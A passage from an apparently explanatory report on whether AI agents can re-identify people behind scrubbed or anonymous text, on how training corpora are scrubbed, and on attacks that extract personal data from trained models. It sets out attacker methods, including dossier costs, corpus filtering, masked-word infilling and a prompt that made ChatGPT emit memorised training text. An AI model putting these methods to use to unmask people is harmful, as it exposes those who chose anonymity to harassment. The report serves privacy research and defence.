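爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives more figures from the study. Three investigators and the agent each answered 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators scored 55 percent on average and cost $284 per person. The agent reached the same score for $16 and 78 percent for $70. A full dossier cost about $100. The sample was small. The investigators also had only about four hours for each volunteer and couldn't interview anyone or visit in person.

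An attacker could use dossiers to fill some of the gaps in a population register. In the invented example of the Vermont nurse, five details left about 48 women. An attacker with a list of those women could get dossiers on all of them for about $4,800 and might learn which one keeps bees. Dossiers on everyone in the United States would cost about $34 billion, so this method is practical only with a shortlist. It also can't recover details that left no trace online, which may be the case for the patient's funeral.

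The agent can also start with a person's name and look for their unsigned text, so an attacker who suspects a particular person doesn't need to have the text first. According to 爱范儿, the agent found anonymous social media accounts that some volunteers had used for years.

Errors limit how much anyone should trust such a match. 爱范儿 reports that 89 volunteers read their dossiers and rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, but 97 percent found at least one mistake. In one case, a family had made a Facebook account for its cat, and the agent mistook the cat for the volunteer's sister. A false detail like this could make the wrong person fit an unsigned post, or rule out the person who wrote it.

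### When most authors cannot be found

In their main tests, Lermen and colleagues assume that everyone the attacker is looking for is in the pool. An attacker with unsigned texts cannot be sure of this.

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 texts and a pool of named profiles. The attack correctly names 45 percent of the authors who are in the pool and gives a wrong name for 0.5 percent of all texts, whether or not the author is in the pool. The 0.5 percent error rate is in line with the LinkedIn test, where 45 percent recall at 99 percent precision means a wrong name for about 0.45 percent of the people sought.

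| Authors in the pool | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (100%) | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 (1%) | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 4 or 5 | 50 | 8% |

The attack is equally good in every row. Its precision falls sharply because it can find fewer people, while the number of texts that could produce a false match stays the same. If 1 percent of the authors are in the pool, a name from this attack is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

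Lermen and colleagues give a general formula for this. Let π be the share of texts whose author is in the pool, and *r* the recall. Let *m* be the share of those texts that get a wrong name, and *f* the share of the other texts that get any name at all. Then

precision = π*r* / [π*r* + π*m* + (1 − π)*f*].

With π = 0.01, *r* = 0.45 and both error rates at 0.005, this gives the 47 percent in the table.

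Lermen and colleagues used the formula to estimate how much recall an attacker would have to give up to keep precision high. They ran their attack, without the tournament, on 5,000 Reddit profiles with a match in the pool and another 5,000 without one. As matches became rarer, recall at 90 percent precision fell and then levelled off at about 9 percent, even when only one profile in 10,000 had a match. The researchers conjecture that an attacker could still identify a few people with confidence in a collection where almost nobody is identifiable.

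Five thousand unmatched profiles are too few to support that conclusion. To keep 90 percent precision with 9 percent recall when one profile in 10,000 has a match, the attack must wrongly name fewer than about one in a million of the profiles without a match. A test on 5,000 profiles can't measure a rate that low, so the estimate must come from a confidence threshold so strict that none of the 5,000 got a name.

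Even with no errors in 5,000 attempts, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.06 percent. At that rate, an attacker with 10,000 texts and 100 findable authors would get nine correct names and about six wrong ones. With only one findable author, the attacker would probably get about six wrong names and no correct ones. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates vary widely when matches are very rare.

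They also argue that a careful attack shouldn't make more wrong guesses on ordinary profiles than on their test profiles. That is reasonable if the attack can detect when it has too little evidence. But the unmatched profiles were compared against only 10,000 candidates, and a larger pool contains more people who happen to resemble the missing author.

An attacker might not need high precision, though. The third row has only 95 names for 10,000 texts, and dossiers on all 95 people would cost about $9,500. An employer looking for a critic could check each name against staff records. The 50 people wrongly named could then be investigated over something they didn't write.

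### Documents from a training corpus

None of these studies used documents from a scrubbed pretraining corpus. The Hacker News and Reddit posts are the closest in origin, since sites like these supply much of the conversational text in training data. But Lermen and colleagues combined each user's posts into one profile, and a corpus may not group posts by user. The 30 ChatGPT conversations are the most similar to scrubbed chat logs, but they came from a group of at most 12 people.

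To test this directly, researchers could draw documents at random from an open corpus, scrub them as a developer would, and ask an agent who wrote them or whom they describe. For signed web pages, they could check the answers against the originals. They would have to count separately the cases in which the agent found the original page, because those wouldn't show whether the details in the text were enough to identify someone. For unsigned pages, they would be exposing people who had chosen to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues avoided testing truly pseudonymous Hacker News and Reddit accounts for ethical reasons.

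Running an agent on all the Reddit documents in Dolma would cost $377 million at $1 per document, and a false-match rate of 0.5 percent would produce nearly 1.9 million wrong names. An attacker would do better to first filter the corpus for documents with many personal details, as Li did with the interviews. Filtering saves money and improves precision, because it raises the share of documents whose subjects the agent can find.

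## Does scrubbing remove what identifies a person?

### Doctors' letters in 1996

Sweeney worked on text before she published her results on hospital tables. *Replacing Personally-Identifying Information in Medical Records, the Scrub System* (Sweeney, 1996) presents a program that removes names and other direct identifiers from letters between doctors.

The obvious method is to take each patient's name, address and phone number from the hospital's database and replace them wherever they occur. Sweeney tried this on a database of 275 children's records with 3,198 letters, and the method found no more than 30 to 60 percent of the identifiers. It missed relatives, nicknames, extra phone numbers and other doctors, because the database had no field for them.

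Scrub imitated the way people skim a page. Sweeney gave five adults seven letters each and 30 seconds per letter to highlight anything that identified someone. They found between 94 and 100 percent of the identifiers, depending on the kind, although they said they hadn't really read the letters. They were recognising names and phone numbers by their form and position. Scrub therefore had a separate detector for each kind of detail, such as a first name, a city or a date. Each detector compared the text with lists and templates and reported how likely a match was. Seven digits with an area code in parentheses scored 85 as a phone number, while seven digits alone scored 40. The detectors shared their results, so after finding "Virginia P. Weston" the program could read a later "Virginia" as a person rather than a state. Scrub found 99 to 100 percent of the identifiers.

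Sweeney's 1997 paper compares simple search and replace with her Scrub program on an invented letter about a seven-year-old gymnast with diabetes. Search and replace missed the girl's nickname, her mother's surname, and her mother's employer and phone number. Scrub replaced all of these and deleted the name of the national junior team, for which it had no suitable substitute. But the letter still gave the girl's age, her illness, the month of her diagnosis and her plan to start competing again soon. A parent from her gymnastics club could probably tell who she was.

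### What a perfect scrub leaves behind

A score of 100 percent means that a program found everything on a predefined list of identifiers. Sweeney's 1996 paper mentions a note about a man who "developed Hodgkins while acting as the U.S. Ambassador to England". The note doesn't name him, but few people have held that post. If a program deleted "England", the note would still describe an American ambassador with Hodgkin's disease. Sweeney concluded that Scrub could reliably remove explicit information but not implicit information, by which she meant a sequence of events that points to one person.

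A year later she wrote that Scrub "merely deidentifies" text. As evidence she cited the history of the girl who set fire to her home at age three, which even a perfect program would have left unchanged. She added that such histories are common in mental health records and discharge notes, which are also among the most sensitive documents a hospital holds.

Sweeney called the attack "reverse scrubbing" and thought the worst threat came from insiders, meaning a doctor, nurse or friend who remembers the case. Her remedy was to leave out unusual records. The computer counted how many records shared each combination of details and dropped a record if too few others matched it, much as k-anonymity later required. It also changed each date to the Monday of that week. But the count covered only the kinds of detail Scrub was meant to replace, so it couldn't have flagged the fire. The threat has grown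 since 1996, because an agent can now find a news story that gives as much detail about an event as some insiders know.

### What developers remove from web text

Developers of open pretraining corpora remove much less than Scrub did. The AI company Hugging Face published FineWeb, a large corpus of English web pages from 2013 to 2024. According to the *FineWeb Datasheet*, the company replaces email addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. It did not replace phone numbers because the patterns for finding them also matched too many other numbers.

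*Dolma* (2024) describes a similar process that also covers phone numbers. The developers replaced each of these details with a placeholder on web pages that contained five or fewer, and deleted pages that contained more. They replaced details in only 0.02 percent of documents and deleted 0.001 percent. Because Reddit posts are short, they deleted every post that contained any of the three types of detail.

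Names usually stay in the text, partly because finding them takes a lot of compute. An email address has a fixed format, so a simple pattern can catch it. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched ten training corpora for the same three kinds of personal detail as Dolma because their formats are fairly standard. Names have no standard format, so finding them takes a model that considers the context, such as those in Presidio, a free Microsoft tool for detecting personal information. Dolma's developers considered their corpus too large to run such a model on.

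Another reason to leave names in, besides cost, is that a corpus without them would teach a model very little about history, science or the news. *The German Commons* (2025) describes a smaller corpus of 154 billion tokens, whose developers used Presidio to remove email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, web addresses, and card and bank account numbers. They didn't remove names, although Presidio can detect them.

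This kind of scrubbing works well on the details it targets. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) examined the Slovak part of FineWeb2, FineWeb's multilingual counterpart. It found placeholders in 3.74 percent of sampled documents and a surviving email address in 0.009 percent, or about one for every 400 documents with a placeholder. Like Scrub's 99 to 100 percent, this result covers only the details on the list. *EngGPT2* (2026), which documents a model trained partly on FineWeb2, warns that names and phone numbers may still be present. People who find their information in the corpus can request its removal through a form.

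Model developers often rely on whatever scrubbing a dataset's publisher has done. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. The developers mask email addresses and phone numbers in text they collect themselves, but not in public datasets, because they consider the publishers to have already dealt with personal information. Phone numbers that they would have masked in their own text can therefore still reach the model through public datasets such as FineWeb2.

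Most web corpora still contain names, which are direct identifiers, so they don't meet even the weaker standard of being de-identified. FineWeb also stores each document's URL, so a reader can often open the original page. Linkage matters mainly for text whose writers never gave their names, such as posts under a pseudonym. Scrubbing changes very little in these posts, because a post about a divorce or an illness rarely includes an email address.

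Dolma splits Reddit threads so that each post or comment is a separate document, and this may protect people more than its scrubbing does. Its developers chose the split because models performed better with it. It also makes it harder to link one person's posts together, which is how reporters identified Thelma Arnold from her searches. But the developers also dropped comments of fewer than 500 characters, and the longer ones that remain are more likely to contain several details about the writer's life.

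### Real people in invented interviews

Suppose a developer did remove the names. Wen and Li built AgentDoxx to find out how many people an agent could still identify. They needed subjects whose names they knew, and made interviews with them as follows:

1. They chose 822 people who had taken questions from the public on the Reddit forum r/IAmA, said who they were, and linked to web pages about themselves.
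2. A model extracted facts about each person from those pages.
3. Another model wrote an interview in which the person talks about using AI at work. It worked in some of the facts but described employers and publications instead of naming them.
4. Two models looked for remaining identifiers and mistakes, and people reviewed every interview that either model flagged. The researchers then removed all personal names.

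The questions came from Anthropic's interviews with professionals, which earlier attacks had used. Thirty people tried to tell the invented interviews from real ones and were right 49.3 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. Eleven could search the web up to ten times per interview, with results from r/IAmA excluded. The five best named between 47.0 and 48.3 percent of the 822 people, and their average times ranged from 41 to 258 seconds per interview. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run, so no company can block their use for this purpose. Some models also named people without searching, apparently from memory.

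The models could suggest several names for one interview, and most suggestions were wrong. For the six strongest configurations with web access, 18 to 45 percent of the suggested names were correct. But among the names these models marked as high-confidence, 89 to 97 percent were correct. An attacker could therefore discard most of the errors by keeping only the high-confidence names, without checking any by hand.

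The models failed mainly because they didn't find the right page. When a search result included the person's name, they identified that person 91 percent of the time, but even the best configuration found the name for only 53 percent of the interviews. Success also depended on occupation. Counting only high-confidence answers, the models named 51 percent of professors on average but 6 percent of actors. A professor's employer, field and publications together usually fit only one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

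### Masking, paraphrase and false details

Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 of the interviews. They drew this sample from interviews that at least one of 12 configurations had already solved, ranging from those solved by only one to those solved by all 12. The share of people identified is therefore much higher than in the full set. Kimi K3, for instance, named just under half of all 822 people but 97 percent of those in the sample.

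| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Named, average of 12 configurations | Named by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Named entities masked | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Named entities masked, then text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Risky passages deleted | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Masking named entities (the names of people, places and organisations, along with details such as dates) with Presidio is a common way to prepare text for release. It changed very little here because most of the identifying information was in ordinary words, such as a description of someone's role together with a project and the years it lasted. Wen and Li report that at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3 percent of the masked interviews. Kimi K3 alone had exactly that score, so the share that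 at least one of the 12 attackers could identify is probably somewhat higher.

Masking may also have caused only part of the fall from 75.1 to 62.0 percent. Wen and Li chose the interviews because attackers had succeeded on them, and the 75.1 percent appears to come from those attempts. Searches return different pages each time, so a second attempt on the unmasked text would probably also have failed in some cases. The other falls in the table are too large for this to explain.

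Replacing true details with plausible false ones of the same kind was the most effective change. It prevented every attacker from identifying the interviewee in 44 interviews, but at least one attacker could still do so in the other 99, or 69 percent. Some models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors, and kept the right candidate. A historian or medical researcher could hardly use the altered text, and a language model trained on it would learn the false details.

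Deleting risky passages worked almost as well, without adding invented details. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to learn which phrases had helped attackers identify people. Deleting the phrases it picked out in the 143 interviews removed six times as much text as masking changed, but still less than 3 percent of the total. Much of what identifies a person may therefore be in a small part of a document, though not the part found by looking for names, places and dates.

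Wen and Li also instructed the attacking models not to identify anyone, which cut the average to 21.6 percent. The instruction could prevent some accidental identifications, but a deliberate attacker would leave it out. In 37 percent of the cases where a model withheld a name, the correct name had already appeared in its search results.

### The best case for an attacker

AgentDoxx shows what agents can do in favourable conditions. Everyone in it had chosen to publicise themselves, and journalists, filmmakers and company heads or founders made up 43 percent of the group. The facts in the interviews came from web pages about the same people. This guaranteed that a source with names existed and that it shared details with the interviews, which are two of the four requirements for linkage. Wen and Li say their figures are not an estimate for the general population.

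The scoring also accepted names similar to the right one, to allow for spelling mistakes, but the threshold was so low that "Michael Green" would pass for "Michael Brown". A few wrong answers may have counted as correct. This can't explain much of the result, since a wrong guess would rarely resemble the right name by chance.

These weaknesses affect the 47 to 48 percent figure more than the comparison between defences, because every defence was tested on the same people and scored the same way. The comparison supports the second premise in the case for the precedent, that identifying combinations of details survive scrubbing, at least for text as detailed as an interview about someone's work.

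### Why discharge letters looked safe

In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) report a much more reassuring result. They ran 15 programs for detecting identifiers on four collections of documents, including 400 German hospital discharge letters. They recommend combining 13 of the programs and replacing any word that at least one of them flags. In the letters, this missed one of 2,800 mentions of people. In a newsletter article of the same name about the study, Maier (2026) writes that pseudonymising clinical free text, which here means replacing each name with an invented one, "has become very safe".

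The researchers tried to identify people in the scrubbed text by matching the most frequent invented names with the most frequent names in the population, which identified nobody. They also compared the words around an unnamed person with the words around known people in other documents. On emails from the energy company Enron, this comparison ranked the right person first 72 percent of the time before scrubbing and 0.9 percent afterwards, or 3.9 percent if the program could first train on examples. On the discharge letters, the success rate after scrubbing was zero without training and 0.7 percent with it.

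The result for the letters is weak evidence of how well scrubbing protects patients, because the attack succeeded only 2.7 percent of the time even on unscrubbed letters. More than half of the patients appear in only one letter, and discharge letters use much the same wording for everyone. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures are due more to the collection of letters than to the protection scrubbing provides.

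The real names had also been removed from the letters before the study began, so the team inserted invented ones. A web search therefore could not have led from a letter to the name counted as correct. The table shows how much this differs from the test in AgentDoxx.

| | AgentDoxx | Discharge letters |
|---|---|---|
| People described | People who had publicised themselves | Hospital patients, under invented names |
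| Attacker | Mostly agents with web search | Programs comparing letters with each other, or a model given ten possible names |
| Sources of names | Web pages about the same people | The letters themselves and a public list of common names |
| Success before scrubbing | 75%, in a sample chosen for earlier successes | 2.7% |
| Success after scrubbing | 62% with named entities masked | 0 to 0.7% |

Both results can be right because they involve different kinds of attack. Maier's summary of the clinical study, "the leak is the identifier you failed to find", is true of attackers who need a name in the text. When a word in the Enron emails was replaced only if two of the programs flagged it, the number of names left rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack's success rate rose fivefold. The agents in AgentDoxx succeeded even after reviewers had removed every personal name, because they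 relied on descriptions of what people did.

Nobody tried to re-identify patients from the discharge letters using an agent with web search. The agent would probably find nothing on most patients, because no public page describes their hospital stay. It might well identify the few whose accidents had made the news, as researchers did with hospital records in Vermont, and the dates left in the letters would help.

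In the third attack, by contrast, a language model was given a passage about one person and had to choose the right name from a list of ten. In court judgments where a neutral placeholder replaced each name, the model was right 34 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. In news and other general text it was right 63 percent of the time, but in the discharge letters it did no better than chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized the judgments and news stories, which are public, but had not been trained on the letters.

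The model did worse when invented names replaced the real ones, scoring 11 percent on the judgments and 29 percent on the general text. The invented names seem to mislead the model, but they give weak protection because an attacker can swap each one for a placeholder and get exactly the same text as in the easier version.

Combining 13 programs also replaced words that identify nobody: 13 percent of such words in the discharge letters and 38 percent in the emails. Yet 9.5 percent of the letters still contained at least one identifier.

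### Guessing the masked words

If scrubbing leaves most of a document in place, an attacker may be able to work out what was under the masks. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, tested this in three steps:

1. A search program picks the 100 background documents most similar to the scrubbed text.
2. A second program finds the passages in them that seem most useful for one particular mask.
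3. A language model reads those passages and fills in the mask, and the process repeats until none are left.

The researchers used Wikipedia biographies, European Court of Human Rights judgments and artificial clinical notes, and varied what the attacker could search. The table shows the share of masked words and phrases that the smaller of their two models recovered exactly.

| What the attacker can search | Biographies | Judgments | Clinical notes |
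|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 1% | 18% |
| Related documents | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| Related documents and the originals of other scrubbed texts | 10% | 14% | 42% |
| All of these and the original of this text | 80% | 66% | 91% |

According to the paper's summary, the attack can recover up to 80 percent of the masked words. That figure applies only when the attacker has the original document, as with many public web pages, and could read the masked words there without the attack.

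Without the original, the attack recovered the text behind few masks, mostly the less sensitive ones. With related documents to search, it restored 12 percent of the quasi-identifiers in the judgments but less than 1 percent of the direct identifiers. Even these rates may be too high, because the related documents included invented news stories and blog posts about each case.

Charpentier and Lison also tested whether the recovered words helped identify the person. A program ranked 127 possible names for each judgment. Random guessing would put the right name in the top ten 8 percent of the time. The program's rate was 28 percent with the masks in place, 32 percent after the smaller model had filled them in from related documents, and 61 percent when the original was available. Without the original, the unmasked text therefore helped more than the recovered words did. The choice of what to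 leave unmasked deserves at least as much attention as whether an attacker can reverse the masks.

These models are small by current standards, with 335 million and 12 billion parameters, and newer ones would probably recover more. Their training data may also have included the biographies and judgments, which would make the attack look stronger than it would be on private text.

### Rewriting by language models

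A more ambitious defence has a language model rewrite the text. Robin Staab and three colleagues published an influential version in 2025. One model infers facts about the writer, such as age or occupation, and another rewrites the passages that revealed them. These steps repeat until the first model can no longer infer anything. This defends against inference from the text alone, but an agent can also compare the text with what it finds online.

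Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, tested how well rewriting text protects against agents with web search. They used 53 of Anthropic's interviews, all of which an agent had already traced to a particular person or a small group such as a paper's authors. The interviews are real conversations, so the results don't depend on invented text, unlike AgentDoxx's. However, the same research group produced both studies, and nobody has confirmed the identities.

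Their own method, AURA, extends Staab's. It first uses a model with web search to look for details that might identify the person, beyond eight standard attributes such as age, sex and location. It then rewrites the text repeatedly, as Staab's method does, and records which passages changed. It restores the rest of the original text and writes several replacements for the changed passages. It selects the version that reveals least, and breaks ties by choosing the one that preserves the most information.

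To measure usefulness, the researchers paired facts about each interviewee's background with facts about what the interviewee had said. A social scientist might use such pairs to study whether teachers worry about AI more than engineers do. The last column below gives the share of pairs that a model could still recover.

| Method | Interviewees named, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 40 | 95.6% |
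| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
| Staab's method | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 7 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, weak setting | 10 | 59.3% |
| Random word replacement, strong setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The counts are for GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest of three attackers overall. The last two rows apply differential privacy to each word, but the setting that stopped every attack also left nothing in the text to study. Masking again gave little protection, since the attacker still named three-quarters of the interviewees.

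AURA differs from Staab's method in two ways. When Li and colleagues limited AURA to the eight standard attributes and ran both methods on the same underlying model, the two allowed nearly the same number of identifications, 10.7 and 11 on average across the attackers. AURA kept more information, 72.7 percent against 66.3, although the margin of error means the true difference could be close to zero. Identifications fell clearly only when AURA also looked for details specific to each person, using a new list for every interview. This supports the argument that no fixed list of details is enough.

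The information that rewriting removed was mostly about who the interviewees were. In the version limited to eight attributes, a model could recover 95 percent of the facts about what people had said but only 75 percent of those about their backgrounds. Nobody in this study trained a language model on the rewritten text, so the effect on a model's performance is unknown. The loss may be acceptable, since training depends more on examples of how people write than on one scientist's job history. Dolma's developers found that the way they handled personal details, such as removing them or inserting placeholders, had no effect on how well their models performed. But those details appeared in only a tiny fraction of the documents, so the result is a poor guide to how rewriting would affect performance.

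Seven out of 53 is also a small count, so the true rate for similar interviews could plausibly be from about 7 to 25 percent. A better model might later identify more people from the same text.

Cost is a greater obstacle for a pretraining corpus than for a few hundred interviews. AURA needs a web search and several rounds of rewriting for each document, and Dolma's developers couldn't afford to run even Presidio. Some developers already use a language model to rewrite web pages into better training text, so they can add privacy instructions at little extra cost. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) takes this approach for a medical model trained partly on FineWeb2. The rewriting model replaces personal details with varied fictional ones but must preserve the medical content. For a patient with a rare disease or an unusual accident, that content may be the most identifying part of the page.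 The developers also train on the original pages, without scrubbing them further.

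## Can people be recovered from a model's outputs?

An attacker who has only a trained model must extract training text and distinguish it from fabricated output before trying to link the training text to anyone.

### How models memorise text

A language model is trained to predict the next token in its training documents. It learns general patterns from most of them and memorises parts of some, although storing all of them would in principle give the best training performance. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) defines a string as extractable if some opening text leads the model to produce it as the most likely continuation. An extractable string is "k-eidetic memorized" if it appears in at most *k* training documents, where *k* is unrelated to the *k* in k-anonymity. A phone number that appears on only one web page may expose its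 owner, whereas a software licence copied on thousands of pages has a large *k* and exposes nobody.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to measure memorisation. To find *discoverable* memorisation, researchers prompt a model with the exact words that came before a passage in training and check whether it reproduces the passage. Many models do so for roughly 1 percent of their training data. *Extractable* memorisation covers only what an attacker can get without having seen the training data, so it is closer to the real risk.

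Repetition and model size both increase memorisation. The training data for GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in several sizes, included one web page that listed some Reddit links many times. When Carlini and colleagues prompted the largest version with the start of a link, it reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times on the page, while the smallest version reproduced none. The wording of the prompt also affects how much memorised text a model reproduces. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but it produced 799 when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159".

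*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), however, reports that how often a personal detail appeared was a poor predictor of whether a model memorised it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller collection of text. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted biographies and other texts in training data, and found that models memorised less when there was more training data or the sensitive text came earlier.

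Staufer (2025) adds in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models are less able to reconstruct unique details about people who are rarely mentioned. Someone who described an illness once under a pseudonym is therefore probably safer from a model than someone whose email signature appears on a hundred pages.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues tested whether an outsider could extract training text from GPT-2:

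1. They generated 600,000 passages, some without a prompt and others from a few words of web text.
2. They ranked the passages by how unexpectedly predictable the model found them. One measure compared this with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the same text.
3. They selected 1,800 highly ranked passages, searched for them online, and asked GPT-2's developers to check them against the training data.

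The model had memorised 604 of the 1,800 passages. Forty-six contained the names of people outside national and international news, and 16 gave private individuals' contact details. One included a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. With the best combination of prompts and ranking, 67 of 100 selected passages were real training text, so an attacker could often recognise such text without access to the corpus.

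The researchers also extracted six people's usernames from a chat that appeared in only one training document. Identifying those people would take a further step. Some of the extracted text was no longer on its original web pages.

Nasr and colleagues later tested deployed models, including the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02 percent of its output tokens belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens. They then found an unusual prompt that made the model stop behaving like an assistant and produce text resembling web pages. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different training passages, which they verified against nine terabytes of public web text.

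They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays. Memorised details appeared in 16.9 percent. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8 percent contained real ones.

The 16.9 percent figure comes from a deliberate attack and doesn't describe normal use. The researchers counted a detail as real if it appeared in the web text, but the rest of the output may not have been true of the same person. They report recovering identifying information about dozens of people from roughly 2,500 outputs with memorised details, perhaps because many of the details belonged to businesses or websites. They informed OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on any other production model they tried.

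### Memorised or guessed?

Memorisation is easiest to verify when researchers know what a model was trained on, so even recent studies often use older, open models. Two studies from 2026 gave such models the text that came before a contact detail in their training data, and got very different results.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses by hand. The largest model they tested reproduced 13.6 percent of them verbatim, and the smallest reproduced 2.7 percent. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested models in 32 languages and found much less reproduction.

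| | Subramani and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | mGPT, 13 billion parameters |
| Prompt | Up to 80 preceding tokens | 100 preceding tokens |
| Email addresses reproduced | 19.6% | 1.1% |
| Phone numbers reproduced | 3.3% to 4.9% | 0.2% |

Luo and colleagues argue that much of what looks like memorisation is guesswork. If a prompt mentions Ruth Alder, a model might produce "ruth.alder" followed by a common email domain without having seen her address. They measured how much of each address or number already appeared in the prompt. This overlap averaged 90 percent for the email addresses the model got right and 50 percent for those it got wrong. When the overlap was below half, the model got almost none right. It could also complete addresses that weren't in its training data if the prompt contained enough of them.

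Some of the email addresses that Subramani and colleagues counted may therefore be guesses. But a model can't guess an IP address from a person's name, and their model reproduced 14 percent of the IP addresses. The models and corpora also differed, so guessing may not explain the whole gap. Luo and colleagues' method can miss memorisation too, because a model may have memorised an address that it could also have guessed. The person loses little privacy in that case, since a stranger could have guessed the address.

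Luo and colleagues also asked the models for personal email addresses and phone numbers without giving any clues. Fewer than 1 percent of the results matched the training data, and the output often included generic addresses beginning with "info" or "service". Both studies measured direct identifiers, but neither counted how often a model repeats an unnamed person's life story, which an attacker would need for linkage.

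Newer commercial models can memorise much longer texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes tests of 14 books on four commercial models. The researchers extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though most attempts produced only part of a first chapter before the text diverged from the book. These results are weak evidence about personal documents, because famous novels are quoted and copied across the web, while a patient's post may exist on one page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also several generations old, and none of these studies measured leaks of personal details from the leading models of late 2026.

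### Training on scrubbed text

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, tested whether scrubbing the training data stops a model from revealing people. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on European Court of Human Rights judgments, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers, then tried three attacks:

- **Extraction:** The attacker knows nothing about the training data, generates a large amount of text and collects the names it contains.
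- **Reconstruction:** The attacker has a scrubbed sentence from the training data and tries to restore a missing name. The model suggests candidates, and the attacker picks the one that makes the whole sentence most probable.
- **Inference:** The attacker has the scrubbed sentence and a list of 100 possible names, including the right one.

Reconstruction and inference are forms of linkage in which the scrubbed sentence serves as the de-identified release and a model trained on the original text serves as the source with names. A developer who publishes a scrubbed corpus but trains a model on the unscrubbed version would be open to both attacks.

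The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large trained on the court judgments.

| | No protection | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, recall | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Extraction, precision | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction, correct | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference, correct | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Recognising training sentences | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

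Scrubbing appears to have stopped the leaks, since a random choice from 100 names would also be right 1 percent of the time. But Lukas and colleagues used the same software to scrub the text and to count the leaks. Any name it failed to recognise stayed in the training data and didn't count as a leak when the model repeated it. They cite a test in which such software found 77 percent of identifiers without special training and 84 to 93 percent with it. They conclude that scrubbing can't fully prevent leaks.

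The last row measures how well an attacker can tell whether a particular sentence was in the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The score of 0.82 for scrubbed text suggests that the model retained a good deal about the sentences even though their names had been removed. This matters because the other attacks look only for names, dates and similar details, and would record no leak if a model repeated word for word the history of the girl who set fire to her home.

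In these experiments, a detail that appeared twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often. Even details that appeared only once sometimes leaked from the unprotected models.

### Removing one person can expose another

A person whose details survive scrubbing may ask the developer to delete them. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that this can expose other people. They fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted email addresses from Enron, each appearing once. They then

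1. gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded the addresses it produced;
2. deleted those addresses from the training data;
3. fine-tuned the original GPT-2 again on what remained and repeated the prompts.

The new model produced addresses that the previous one hadn't. It took four rounds of deletion before the same prompts yielded no more. Retraining without deleting anything revealed fewer new addresses, so random variation in training doesn't explain the effect. The first model had nearly memorised most of the newly exposed addresses.

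Adding people to the training data can also expose those already in it. When the researchers increased the number of email addresses tenfold, the model produced the original ones up to about 7.5 times as often. Many addresses share first names and formats, so training on one can help a model reproduce another.

Deleting one person's record from a table can also expose someone else. In the hospital release with k = 2, deleting Ruth Alder's row would leave only one woman born in 1951. The hospital could see this by counting rows, but a developer would have to retrain the model and attack it again. The experiments used small models fine-tuned on email addresses, so they don't show how often deletion requests would expose people in a full pretraining corpus.

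### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits each record's influence on the trained model without having to recognise personal details. Under the definition given earlier, adding or removing one record can make any set of possible models at most e^ε times as likely. Lukas and colleagues used a version that adds a small allowance, δ, to that limit.

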